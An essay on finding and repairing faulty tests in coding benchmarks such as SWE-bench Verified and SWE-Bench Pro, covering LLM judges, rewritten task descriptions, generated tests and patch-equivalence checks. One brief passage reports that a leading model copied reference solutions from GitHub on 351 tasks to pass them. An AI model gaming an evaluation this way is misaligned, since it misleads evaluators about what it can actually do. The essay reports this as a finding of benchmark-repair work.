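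Auto Benchmark Audit found 14 of the 21 faults behind repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed independently, or 17 counting partial matches. Reviewers also confirmed 23 of 25 major faults sampled from its audit of SWE-bench Verified. That is good evidence that its flags on Verified are usually right, but it doesn't show how many over-strict tests the tool misses. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool that cross-checks a task's files against one another and costs under $15 for 50 bioinformatics tasks. On those tasks, with the same model, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of 24 known faults and the other tool found 13.

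An auditing tool's measured detection rate can depend heavily on whether the tool must identify the right fault or only the right task. Park's Task Verification Bench, which Aggarwal and Hu describe, scores these tools against defects that benchmark maintainers have acknowledged. Park found that counting a task as detected when a tool flags it for any reason overstates the share of defects found by up to 54 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu's own 89% also counts flags this way. Their judges look for only one kind of fault, which limits the problem, and on 86 of the 93 tasks with revised tests, at least one patch that had failed the original tests passed the new ones. But a judge could still have flagged the wrong assertion in some of the validation tasks.

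### A judge that writes its own patches

The judge in Arctic-SWE comes closest to the missing proof. Liu and colleagues built it to clean up training tasks for coding models. It runs on Qwen3.8-27B and has the description, the tests, the reference patch and a working copy of the project. For each task it writes two kinds of patch and runs them through the same scoring program that training uses:

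- A plausible but wrong patch, written from the description alone. If it passes, the tests are too loose.
- A correct patch that works differently from the reference. If it fails, the tests are over-restrictive.

Of 17,861 training tasks, the judge flagged 3,143 (17.6%) as too strict and 5,351 (30.0%) as too loose. The too-strict share ranged from 8% in the R2E-Gym collection to 23% in SWE-rebench V2. All of these tasks had already passed the usual test runs before and after the reference patch.

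Running the patch means the judge doesn't have to guess whether the tests would reject it. But the judge still decides whether its alternative patch is correct, and Liu and colleagues did not have people confirm those decisions or rerun the patches independently. The rate could also be too low, because the judge may miss a correct patch that the tests reject. Each task also gets only one verdict, so an over-strict suite that has the other fault too may be counted only under that fault.

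Liu and colleagues argue that a judge who only reads a task can find tests that demand too much, but not tests that accept wrong patches, because nobody has written those patches yet. If so, a quick first reading is better for finding over-strict tests than weak ones, and evaluators can run code only for the tasks that look suspicious.

### Screen, confirm, then ask people

These results support a three-stage procedure, similar to the order in which OpenAI screened SWE-Bench Pro. The figures for Verified come from Aggarwal and Hu's data and indicate roughly how much work it takes.

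1. **Screen every task.** Have two models from different companies read the description and the evaluation tests, and ask each to name the offending assertion and a reasonable fix that would fail it. First try the prompt on tasks with known answers, and count a success only if the model names the right fault. The judging in Aggarwal and Hu's study cost $94 for 1,343 tasks, about 7 cents each. On Verified, this stage sets aside 296 tasks, flags 117 and leaves 87 in dispute.

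2. **Confirm the flags by execution.** Loosen the named assertion, apply the three conditions and rerun patches that failed only evaluation tests. Add some wrong patches that the new tests ought to reject, because the three conditions don't detect a test that has become too loose. If a benchmark has no stored patches, a model can write correct alternatives, as in Arctic-SWE. On Verified, at least one failed patch passed on 86 of the 117 flagged tasks.

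3. **Send the disputed cases to people.** On Verified these are the 87 tasks that split the judges and the 31 flagged tasks without a newly passing patch, 118 in all. Nine of the 31 had no suitable patch to rerun, and on 15 the model declined to loosen the tests. People should also read a sample of the newly passing patches from the other 86 tasks before anyone credits them as correct, and a few of the unflagged tasks to see what the models missed. Reviewers will decide faster if they get the assertion and a specific patch that fails it, along with the description.

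## Repairing the task: changing the tests or the description

Once reviewers have found an over-strict test, the benchmark's maintainers can drop the task, loosen the test, add the missing detail to the description or write new tests. In pylint-4551, for example, the hidden tests import a helper function called `get_annotation` that the description doesn't mention. The options there look like this:

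| Option | In pylint-4551 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the task | Remove it from the benchmark | Quick, and adds no new mistakes | Loses a realistic task |
| Loosen the test | Check the finished diagram instead of importing the function | Accepts any patch that draws the right diagram | May stop checking something important |
| Complete the description | Tell the solver to write `get_annotation`, and where | Leaves the original tests alone | Gives away part of the developer's design |
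| Write new tests | Draw diagrams for many kinds of type hint | Can also catch wrong patches | May be over-strict too |

Dropping tasks reduces precision less than one might expect. The margin of error on a resolve rate shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting a benchmark from 731 tasks to 642 widens it by about 7%. The bigger drawback is that harder tasks tend to draw more complaints about their tests, so dropping the disputed tasks makes the benchmark easier as well as fairer.

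Loosening a test works best when the new assertion checks something a user could observe. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the database Redis, where scripts could pass a number in scientific notation to a command that accepts only ordinary digits. One successful patch changed the code that connects Redis to the scripting language, and another changed Redis's bundled number-formatting library. A test that runs a script and reads the stored value accepts both patches, but a test that checks for a call to a particular helper function may not. Loosening a test too much can let wrong patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu made a model loosen tests that were probably fair, many of the patches that then passed were wrong.

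### Adding the missing details to the description

Deng and colleagues completed the descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro from the start and left the text of the tests alone. Each description has up to three parts:

- The problem statement explains what is wrong or missing. Writers pieced it together from commit messages, bug reports and discussions, which sometimes contained very little. One original message said only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)".
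- The requirements list behaviour that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact error message, a requirement gives that message.
- The interface lists the classes and functions that the reference patch created or changed, with their inputs, outputs and file paths. It appears only where the tests need it.

One task asks for Google Books as a backup data source for Open Library, a book catalogue. Its description gives details that no solver could have guessed in full. Under the requirements, a list called `STAGED_SOURCES` must include "google_books", and the program must log a warning and skip a book if Google returns several matches. The interface specifies a function named `fetch_google_book`, which takes an ISBN and returns Google's raw response, or `None` if the request fails.

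Deng and colleagues measured how much the extra parts matter by removing them. GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false rejections, because solvers with less guidance write more varied patches and the tests accept only a few of them. False rejections probably explain a large part of the drop, but the extra parts also specify what to build and which files to edit, so some of the patches written without them may have been wrong. Someone would have to read the failed patches and count the correct ones to separate the two effects.

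The main objection to these additions is that they give away the solution. Deng and colleagues say that the requirements never do, but the Google Books interface also lists a class named `AmazonLookupWorker` and explains that it sends up to ten Amazon identifiers at a time. This class is part of how the original developer reorganised the program and isn't needed to understand the request. Snorkel AI uses this description as an example of over-specification on the front page of its competing benchmark, *Senior SWE-Bench*. The description has 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols, while the Snorkel task shown for contrast has 639 characters and no code symbols. The two tasks are different, and Snorkel had an obvious reason to pick an extreme case.

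A second objection is that many of the listed details go untested, which leads to false acceptances rather than false rejections.

Whether the extra detail is a flaw depends on what the score is meant to measure. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their setup tests how well a model implements a detailed request, not how well it resolves an ambiguous one. Completing a description also changes which patches count as correct. Once the description requires `get_annotation`, a patch without that function no longer meets the request, so rejecting it is fair.

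### Two repairs of SWE-Bench Pro

Two teams repaired SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, after OpenAI and others had found problems with it. The larger effort was *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which shares a lead author, Jeff Da, with the original benchmark. It repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks, discarded 89, and made only general improvements to the grading program for the other 251.

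An automated audit first checked every task and flagged 387, which engineers revised until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed. Passing the audit turned out to be weak evidence that a task was sound, because the next round flagged 200 tasks and led to all 89 discards. In that round, a language model compared each description with the tests and the reference patch. Separately, four combinations of model and coding tool attempted every task, and another model looked for failed patches that fitted a reasonable reading of the description. This second check found 39 suspicious tasks that the comparison had missed.

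Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. If a hidden test checked behaviour that the reference patch added, the description had to state that behaviour, but not how to implement it. The engineers discarded tasks whose tests were wrong, and did not rewrite tests to match descriptions or descriptions to match wrong tests. A final review of the whole benchmark led to many more repairs.

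| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Test requires something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the test | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The first two rows cover 156 tasks, or 21% of the original benchmark. That is close to the 23% to 25% in OpenAI's audit when weak tests are excluded, although the two teams used different categories. Many of the grading repairs were precautions, so the 480 repaired or discarded tasks do not imply a fault rate of 66%. In four Go projects, for example, the grader had run every test in the repository, and Dan and colleagues limited it to the relevant ones. This prevented failures from lack of memory or time, but many correct patches would have passed without the change.

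One of the repaired descriptions is for a task from Vuls, a security scanner. Vuls lists the applications installed on a Mac. When it cannot read an application's name, the hidden test requires it to use the folder name without the `.app` ending, so `Sample.app` becomes `Sample`. The original description said to preserve names exactly, and solvers kept the ending. The new description says to remove it.

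The team sometimes dropped a task because it couldn't state the missing detail without explaining how the developer had written the fix. It dropped another because the interface specified one type of object as a function's input, while the test passed in a different type. Changing the test could have fixed the mismatch, but the team had a rule against changing tests. That rule keeps the meaning of the tests stable and makes repairs easy to review, but it also means losing tasks that a small change to a test might have saved.

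### Checking a repair with a fresh pair of eyes

To check a revised description, Dan and colleagues gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. They kept the revision only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is much better evidence than rerunning the reference patch, because that patch passed before the repair too.

Even if one engineer's patch passes, the tests may still reject many other correct patches. Suppose they reject a share *r* of the correct patches that people would write from the new description. One engineer who writes a correct patch will pass with probability 1 − *r*, and *k* independent engineers who each write one will all pass with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. If the tests reject 30% of correct patches, a check with one engineer will miss the problem 70% of the time, while a check with three will miss it only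 34% of the time.

The check also doesn't catch descriptions that give away too much of the solution. A description that copied the reference patch line by line would pass easily, because the engineer would have little left to decide. Dan and colleagues looked for such leaks separately, and engineers rejected these flags more often than any other kind. They dismissed 26, while 18 led to edits in the released benchmark. Readers can disagree about whether a text is a necessary specification or a hint.

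The smaller effort, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revised 102 tasks drawn from public complaints and outside audits. Dan and colleagues report that its creators checked the revisions by having models attempt the tasks. Running a model many times on the same task is cheap, which helps with the small-sample problem. But a model may pass a flawed task because it has memorized the original fix or makes the same arbitrary choice as the developer. It may also fail a sound task that is simply hard.

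### Why scores went up in one repair and down in the other

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 resolves 638 of the 642 tasks, or 99.4%. The lowest-scoring of the eleven systems tested, which uses Claude Haiku 5.5, resolves 87.2%. Scores reported in 2025 on the original benchmark were far lower, but much of the difference comes from better models.

Dan and colleagues examined 27 repaired descriptions. Of these, 18 belonged to tasks that every system had failed on the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The Vuls task, for example, went from no successes to success for every system shown.

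Fixing the grading program can change the grade of the same patch. In one Flipt task, a correct patch also had to update a sample configuration file. The hidden tests changed the same line of that file, so the old grader could not add its tests and marked the patch as failed. The new grader first restores the files that the tests will change, and the patch passes. The fault had caused 44 failed runs across two models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

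Discarding 89 of the original 731 tasks may also have helped raise Claude Opus 5's score to 99.4%. If it had failed all 89, its score on the original 731 would have been 87.3%, so discarding them could alone account for up to 12 points.

In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the main reported change was from pass to fail. The benchmark blocked access to websites where solvers could find the original fix, and for one model, 186 passes became failures while only 15 failures became passes. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks, and that it passed only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. The tests were right to pass the copied patches, which were correct, but those passes were little evidence of the model's ability.

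Repairing a benchmark and blocking cheating at the same time can leave the total score nearly unchanged even when hundreds of grades change, so it helps to publish the two effects separately. Stored patches can be graded again after a change to the tests or the grader, but if the description changes, the systems have to attempt the task again because they wrote their old patches for a different request.

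### Writing stricter tests

The repairs so far mostly deal with correct patches that fail. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, set out to catch wrong patches that pass. Yu had also led UTBoost, an earlier attempt that added effective tests to only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the description, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests.
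2. The model looks for new tests that are tied to the reference patch, such as those that require exact wording, and rewrites them more generally.
3. The system finds code affected by the reference patch that no test runs, and asks the model for tests of that code.
4. The model writes mutants, which are variations of the reference patch that should contain a subtle mistake but still pass the original tests.
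5. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves like the reference patch. If one that behaves the same fails the new tests, the system loosens them. If one that behaves differently passes, the system adds a test to reject it.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. They rejected at least one of these patches on 251 of the 500 tasks, and the leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. One rejection, on an Astropy task, was clearly fair. The description required the program to read commands and the marker "NO" in any mixture of upper and lower case, but one mutant that passed the original tests accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No".

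The second step loosens some tests, but not enough. In astropy-13033, a new test at first required an entire error message. The rewritten version requires only the column names and the phrases "expected", "found" and "first column". A message saying that `'time'` should come before `'flux'` would still fail.

A more basic problem is that the fifth step treats a mutant as wrong if the models judge that it concerns the reported bug and behaves differently from the reference patch. A patch can behave differently and still be correct, like the `mean(xs)` patch that returns `None`, and SWE-ABS could easily add a test that rejects it. The mutants that behave the same as the reference provide little protection against this, because they are the model's failed attempts to introduce mistakes. In the example that Yu and colleagues print, the mutant differs from the reference only by a missing comment.

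Their main example of a wrong patch is also debatable. The task asks Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The new test uses a number as the password, and 25 patches without the conversion fail. Someone might well type a numeric password without quotation marks, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a strict reviewer could call this a wide test.

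### Why 53 in 500 is not a false-rejection rate

Despite the loosening steps, 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to the reference patch. One involved pytest, which crashed in a certain mode when it tried to display binary data. The reference patch fixed this with a function that shortens long values, and set the limit at 42 characters instead of the function's usual 240. A new test required the limit of 42, although nobody had asked for it.

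Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before calculating their main results, but they still call 53 in 500 a "false-negative rate" of 10.6%. As Wu and colleagues note, this figure counts tasks rather than patches. The two rates can be far apart. Suppose that each of the 500 tasks has 20 correct patches, so that 1,060 of the 10,000 patches belong to the 53 faulty tasks. If only those tasks' tests reject correct patches, the false-negative rate for patches is 10.6% only when they reject all 1,060.

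| Share of the 1,060 that the faulty tests reject | Correct patches rejected | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 530 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 1,060 | 10.6% |

In this example, the 10.6% figure is right only if the faulty tests reject every correct patch for those tasks and no other test rejects a correct patch. The figure also describes the tests before they were revised. The 2,184 rejections came from the revised tests, whose false-rejection rate is unknown.

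The 53 tasks are worth rechecking even after the revision. When Yu and colleagues left them out, the number of rejected patches fell from 2,184 to 1,683, so about 11% of the tasks accounted for 501 rejections, or 23% of the total. These rejections may all be correct, but I would reread them first.

Yu and colleagues also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained logic errors and 35 were incomplete. In slides for a 2026 conference, they instead give 46 and 29, and report moderate agreement between the reviewers. All the main categories are types of mistake, and there is no category for correct patches that the new tests rejected. The study therefore helps explain what went wrong in bad patches, but it can't show how many of the 2,184 were correct.

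### Measuring acceptance and detection together

SWEPatchTest measures both kinds of error in tests that AI systems write. Lu and colleagues collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and sorted them into 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect ones. Each AI system reads a bug report and writes a set of tests, which then runs on every patch for that task. The main scores are:

- The acceptance rate is the share of correct patches that pass. Lu and colleagues calculate it for each task and then average over all 619, so a task with many patches counts no more than one with few.
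- The detection rate is the share of incorrect patches that fail, averaged in the same way.
- The joint rate is the share of tasks on which the tests accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. The tests must also fail on the unfixed code and pass with the reference patch.

If a run crashes or times out without giving a clear result, it counts as neither acceptance nor detection.

| System that wrote the tests | Acceptance | Detection | Joint |
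|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.20% | 88.57% | 9.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.76% | 85.91% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.64% | 80.24% | 5.98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.47% | 74.12% | 5.49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the best detection rate, but its tests accept only about half of the correct patches. Even tests that rejected every patch would score 100% on detection, so someone who looked only at that rate would choose GPT-5.6 Sol to write replacement tests and could end up with more false rejections than before.

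Some of those false rejections would be easy to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the unfixed code and passed with the reference patch for only 59.29% of tasks, and a maintainer would discard the tests for the rest. But the remaining tests would still reject at least 15% of correct patches, on average. Even if every accepted correct patch belonged to a task that survived this check, the average acceptance rate on those tasks would be at most 50.20 / 59.29, or about 85%.

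The joint rate makes the tests look worse than they are, because one misclassified patch makes the whole task count as wrong. The average task has about 133 patches. If the tests classified each patch correctly 98% of the time, and errors were independent, they would classify all 133 correctly on only about 7% of tasks.

A larger problem is that patches are labelled "correct" if they passed the official tests and "incorrect" if they failed. Lu and colleagues first used a language model and some manual review to remove tasks with weak or over-strict tests, but some evidently remain. In a task from the web server Caddy, users wanted to give several addresses for the server to listen on. The official tests check the order of the addresses, which the bug report doesn't mention. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order and accepted a patch labelled incorrect. That counted as a missed error, although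 the patch may well have done what the report asked. GPT-5.6 Sol's test also required an error message when the user gave no addresses, which the report didn't ask for either, so it wrongly rejected a patch labelled correct.

Some patches may also be wrongly labeled correct because the official tests were too weak to reject them. A better set of tests would reject these patches and so have a lower acceptance rate. The 50.20% is therefore best read as agreement with the official tests on the patches they passed. It is still a strong warning, since weak official tests would have to be extremely common to explain the whole gap.

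### Tests written for each patch

Another approach is to write the tests after the patch is submitted. In Senior SWE-Bench, requests for new features read like short messages from a colleague and leave many choices open. Once a system submits its patch, an AI agent writes tests to fit it. Snorkel AI explains that the agent follows an expert's instructions, which the system never sees. If a patch calls its new function `get_hint` instead of `get_annotation`, the tests can use that name and still check the resulting diagram.

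Snorkel AI calibrates each task by running this process three times on the reference patch and three times on the unchanged code. The reference patch must pass every time, and the unchanged code must not. The extra tests add a median of about 11% to the running time, and Snorkel discards fewer than 5% of runs. A patch must also pass a fixed set of tests, so adaptation affects only part of the grade. On the current leaderboard, the top-ranked system passes both sets of tests in 61.8% of its runs.

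Scores are hard to compare because two systems that attempt the same task may face different tests, and one may get an easier set by chance. The agent might also base its idea of the right answer on the patch it is testing and miss a mistake. The expert's instructions should limit both problems, but three successful runs are not enough to rule them out. An agent that wrongly fails a patch one time in five would still pass it three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The reference patch is also a poor stand-in for an unusual solution, since the expert probably had it in mind when writing the instructions.

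Small differences in score on this leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another. With about 100 tasks, the usual margin of error on a score near 60% is close to 10 points, not counting variation in the tests. Evaluators could measure that variation by having the agent write several sets of tests for the same patch and counting how often the grade changes. They should also keep the tests with each result and regrade a fixed collection of patches whenever they replace the model that writes the tests.

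### Checks in both directions

Many existing quality checks look for only one of the two errors. Liu and colleagues examined the filters that several collections of training tasks use and found that they check whether tests are too strict, but never whether a wrong patch would pass. SWE-ABS concentrates on tests that accept wrong patches. A single test can have both faults. For example, the Flipt test for the `isnotoneof` operator rejects a working operator and accepts a broken one.

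Before releasing a repaired task, maintainers should check that:

1. **The unfixed code fails and the reference patch passes.** Run each several times in a clean environment. This catches broken repairs but says little about other patches. In one Flipt task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the unchanged code failed as it should, but a new cache that never stored anything would have passed.

2. **Different correct patches pass.** Use patches that people have reviewed without relying on the old grade, and choose ones that solve the problem in different ways. For a new description, ask several people or models who haven't seen the reference patch to solve the task from the text.

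3. **Plausible wrong patches fail.** Include one that handles only the example in the bug report, and one that breaks a related feature. If the repair loosened a test, include a patch that the removed assertion was right to reject.

4. **Every requirement has a source.** Trace each assertion to the description or an existing convention, as in the triage of a failed patch. For each sentence added to the description, check that it explains what the program should do, and that it gives a name or a location only when a test can't do without it.

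The second and third checks are more reliable with more patches. If a repaired test wrongly rejects 10% of correct patches, ten independently chosen correct patches have a 35% chance of all passing. With 29 patches, the chance falls to about 5%. The same arithmetic applies to wrong patches that should fail. Few tasks have that many reviewed patches of each kind, so maintainers will often have to accept less certainty about each task and check a larger sample across the whole benchmark.

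## Checking whether two patches behave the same

Repairing a task takes time. A reviewer who only needs to know whether one rejected patch should have passed can instead compare its behaviour with the reference patch's. If the two behave the same and the reference patch is correct, the rejected patch is also correct, even if its code looks different.

The patch has already failed a test that the reference passes, so unless the environment or the log is wrong, the two differ somehow. They can still count as equivalent, but only if the difference lies outside the behaviour that matters. In pylint-4551 the difference was the name of a helper function, and in django-11790 it was whether Django stored 255 as a number or as text. Comparing the finished diagrams in the first case, or the web pages in the second, would show no difference. The reviewer therefore has to decide first where to compare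 the patches, and the best place is usually the outermost point that the bug report mentions, such as a command's output or a function that users call directly.

Checking for identical behavior won't help a patch that made a different but reasonable choice. In django-16667, the reference patch returns "0-0-0" for an impossible date, while another correct patch returns whatever the user submitted, a difference that users of the widget could see. Because a correct patch can behave differently from the reference, a difference calls for review. Wu and colleagues add that a difference is the strongest evidence against a patch when the program should accept the input and the requirement determines the correct result.

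### Why no program can settle every case

A checker that always gave the right answer would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The halting problem asks for a program that can look at any program M and input w and say whether M eventually stops. Suppose that someone had written a perfect equivalence checker. For any M and w, we could give it these two functions:

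```python
def f(x):
    run(M, w)   # discard any output or error
    return 0

def g(x):
    return 0
```

If M stops on w, then `f` returns 0 for every `x`, as `g` does, and the checker outputs "equivalent". If M runs forever, `f` never returns and the checker outputs "different". The checker could therefore determine whether M stops on w, for every M and w. No program can do that, so no perfect equivalence checker can exist.

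The proof rules out only a checker that is right about every pair of programs. A checker can still correctly decide whether many pairs behave the same and return "unknown" for the rest.

### A small proof

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values. At each branch it follows both sides and records the condition for each, which produces a list of paths and their results. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, then searches for an input on which two versions of the program give different results. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the versions are equivalent.

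The `mean(xs)` patches are simple enough to check by hand. All of them call `sum` and `len`, which no patch changes, so we can write *s* and *n* for the results without looking inside those functions. Regression verification, the name for proving that two versions of a program agree, relies heavily on this shortcut. For an ordinary list, `not xs` is true exactly when *n* is 0, which leaves two cases:

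| Case | Reference | `try`/`except` | Drops `not` |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 0 | 0.0 | division fails, so 0.0 | division fails, so it crashes |
| *n* > 0 | *s*/*n* | *s*/*n* | 0.0 |

To compare the reference with the `try`/`except` patch, the solver looks for values of *s* and *n* that satisfy

(*n* = 0 and 0.0 ≠ 0.0) or (*n* > 0 and *s*/*n* ≠ *s*/*n*).

No values of *s* and *n* make the two patches return different results, so they agree on lists of every length, which no finite number of tests could show. For the patch that drops `not`, the solver would find a solution such as *s* = 1 and *n* = 1. This is the list `[1]`, for which the reference returns 1.0 and the wrong patch returns 0.0. A reviewer can run that input to confirm the difference.

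The proof assumes that `xs` is an ordinary list of numbers. If a caller passes a NumPy array with two or more elements, `not xs` raises an error and the reference crashes, while the `try`/`except` patch returns the correct average. Whether the two patches are equivalent depends on whether callers may pass arrays, which is unclear from the bug report.

### Loops, state and external calls

The proof was short partly because the loop was hidden inside `sum`. If a patch changes a loop, symbolic execution has to follow the loop one iteration at a time. A loop with one `if` inside can have 2^*k* paths after *k* iterations, which is more than a million after 20. Many tools stop after a fixed number of iterations, so their results cover only inputs that need no more than that.

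Induction sometimes avoids the limit. The checker assumes the two loops agree after some number of rounds and proves they still agree after one more. This works well if both loops advance in step, but it is much harder if one patch replaces the loop with a formula. Some of these proofs show only that the two versions agree whenever both finish, so one could still run forever.

A function may change state, such as an object, a file or a database row, as well as return a value. The check has to compare the return value and all of these changes. If it leaves one out, it can treat two patches as equivalent when users would notice the difference.

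Calls to outside code are hard to compare because the solver often cannot analyze that code. It can treat a call as always returning the same result for the same arguments, but that is false for a clock or a web service. If one patch calls a different library function that does the same job, the solver may report a difference that doesn't exist.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, consider fully formal methods impractical for arbitrary repositories, which combine many frameworks and languages. Patch graders have used related methods on small programs. Wu and colleagues, for example, describe a check that uses the tool Pex to search for inputs that violate a written specification, then replays those inputs on the patched code. Few repositories have such specifications, and the search is still bounded. For most benchmark tasks, a proof is realistic only when the two patches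 differ in a few lines of self-contained code.

### Looking for differences in 638 Java patches

Differential testing runs two versions of the code on the same inputs and compares the results. It cannot prove that the versions are equivalent, but it works on code with loops, state and libraries because it runs the code.

Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, tried this on 638 patches that 14 repair tools had produced for Defects4J. All of the patches passed the developers' tests. Earlier researchers had labelled 257 as correct and 381 as incorrect, mostly by comparing them with the human fix. The check had three steps:

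1. Two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, each ran 30 times on the program with the developer's fix. They invented inputs and recorded what the program did as the expected result.
2. Each new test ran three times on that same program. Ye and colleagues discarded tests that failed, since those were flaky.
3. The remaining 4.5 million tests ran on the patches. A single failure meant that a patch behaved differently from the developer's.

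Of the 257 "correct" patches, 160 had the same code as the developer's, and none of those failed. Among the other 97, the tests found differences in 16. Ye and colleagues examined these by hand and concluded that ten were wrong, and the researchers who had labelled them as correct agreed. Two of the ten, both from CapGen, had the developer's line in the wrong place and ran out of memory on ten generated inputs. The failing inputs revealed a problem the researchers had missed, because a memory failure is hard to predict by reading a one-line patch.

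The other six differences were false alarms:

| Cause | Patches | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless input | 1 | The generator set a tolerance to about −1397, but the program compares tolerances with absolute values |
| Location of an error | 2 | The patch raised the right exception from a different function |
| Rounding | 1 | The patch returned 15.104412573075518 instead of 15.104412573075516 |
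| Imperfect reference | 2 | The patch raised an error on an illegal input that the reference let through |

In the rounding case, the patch calculated the logarithm of a factorial and the reference added up logarithms, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic. The developer had also stored answers for small numbers, and one of these differed in the last digits. A solver using exact real numbers would have found the formulas equal.

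Ye and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, or 6 of 257 patches. Those 257 include the 160 patches with identical code, which could hardly fail the check, the ten mislabelled patches, and two more wrong ones that the researchers found when they read the 81 patches with no detected difference. Excluding all of these leaves 85 correct patches, 6 of which (7%) raised false alarms. The 7% rate is more useful to someone hoping to rescue unusual patches, but it is probably still too low, because the study counted a patch as correct only if it was equivalent to the developer's.

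The tests also found no difference in 107 of the 381 patches labelled incorrect (28%). They did worst on the Closure project, where they caught only 9 of 37 and the test generators struggled with complicated input data and private methods. Across all projects, the test suites that caught a wrong patch covered 84% of the branches in the repaired classes on average, compared with 51% for the suites that did not. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that two patches behave the same if the tests barely reached the changed code.

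Generating the tests took nearly 90% of the computing time. With EvoSuite, the whole process averaged about 14.5 minutes per patch, but the same tests can check any later patch for the same bug.

### PatchDiff on SWE-bench Verified

Python has had no equally reliable test generators. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, tried two of them, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 patches. Neither found a single difference from the reference, partly because both often failed to produce any tests at all. PatchDiff, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, found differences in 56 of the 133. It asks a language model to write tests for one purpose, which is to make two patches behave differently:

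1. It skips any patch that is identical to the reference apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records which functions call which. From these records it picks functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It keeps at most ten, preferring those closest to the change.
3. For each function, it gives the model both patches, the relevant code and examples of how the tests reach the change.
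4. The model compares the patches and writes ten test files, each of which should pass with one patch and fail with the other. If a file doesn't separate them and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets two chances to fix it.
5. It discards tests that reach the changed code by some other route, then runs the rest 20 times with each patch. A test counts if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

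The last rule is less strict than it seems. Suppose a test fails at random 5% of the time with either patch, and is run 20 times with each. The chance that it passes every run with one patch and fails at least once with the other is 2 × 0.95²⁰ × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 46%. For a rescue, it would be safer to require the failure to repeat too.

In the audit of 877 accepted patches mentioned earlier, 215 of the 260 patches that PatchDiff flagged had passed all of the developers' tests, including those that SWE-bench doesn't normally run. The reasons behind the verdicts on the 77 that Wang and colleagues examined by hand were these:

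| Verdict | Patches | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | 11 broke something else, 6 fixed only part of the bug, 3 made harmful unrelated changes, 2 had plain coding errors |
| Correct | 4 | 2 lacked an unrelated change from the reference, 2 differed only on illegitimate inputs |
| Uncertain | 51 | The bug report did not settle which behaviour was right |

PatchDiff exposed a real mistake in one patch for sympy-22714. SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The patch stopped the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. When PatchDiff's test tried an imaginary coordinate, the reference correctly rejected it, but the patch accepted it.

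In matplotlib-25311, two patches behaved differently, but the difference did not show whether either was wrong. Saving a figure to a file crashed because the plotting library tried to save the figure's canvas, the object that draws it on screen. One patch left the canvas out, so it was missing when the figure was loaded again. With the reference patch, the canvas remained available. The bug report's only requirement was that saving work, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the canvas had to be preserved.

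A grader that rejected all 77 patches would wrongly reject at least four (5%), and as many as 55 (71%) if all the uncertain patches were correct. The range is wide because automatic comparison does little to clarify what the original request meant.

PatchDiff is also untested as a way to rescue correct patches that were rejected, because Wang and colleagues tried it only on accepted ones. Given a rejected patch, the model might write a test that depends on the same detail that made the hidden test fail, such as a test that calls `get_annotation` in pylint-4551. Anyone adapting the tool should restrict its tests to behaviour that users can see and tell it which detail is in dispute.

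### Comparing the route instead of the result

PATCH-SIM, which Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017) describe in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, compares the statements that a program executes instead of its results. It needs no reference patch. It assumes that a good patch hardly changes how the program runs on tests that already passed, but changes it a lot on tests that failed. For each test, it records the sequence of statements before the patch (*a*) and after it (*b*), and calculates

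distance = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer of *a* and *b*).

The longest common subsequence of *a* and *b* is the longest sequence you can get from both by deleting items. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if any passing test has a distance of 0.25 or more. It also rejects the patch if the largest distance among passing tests equals or exceeds the average distance among failing tests.

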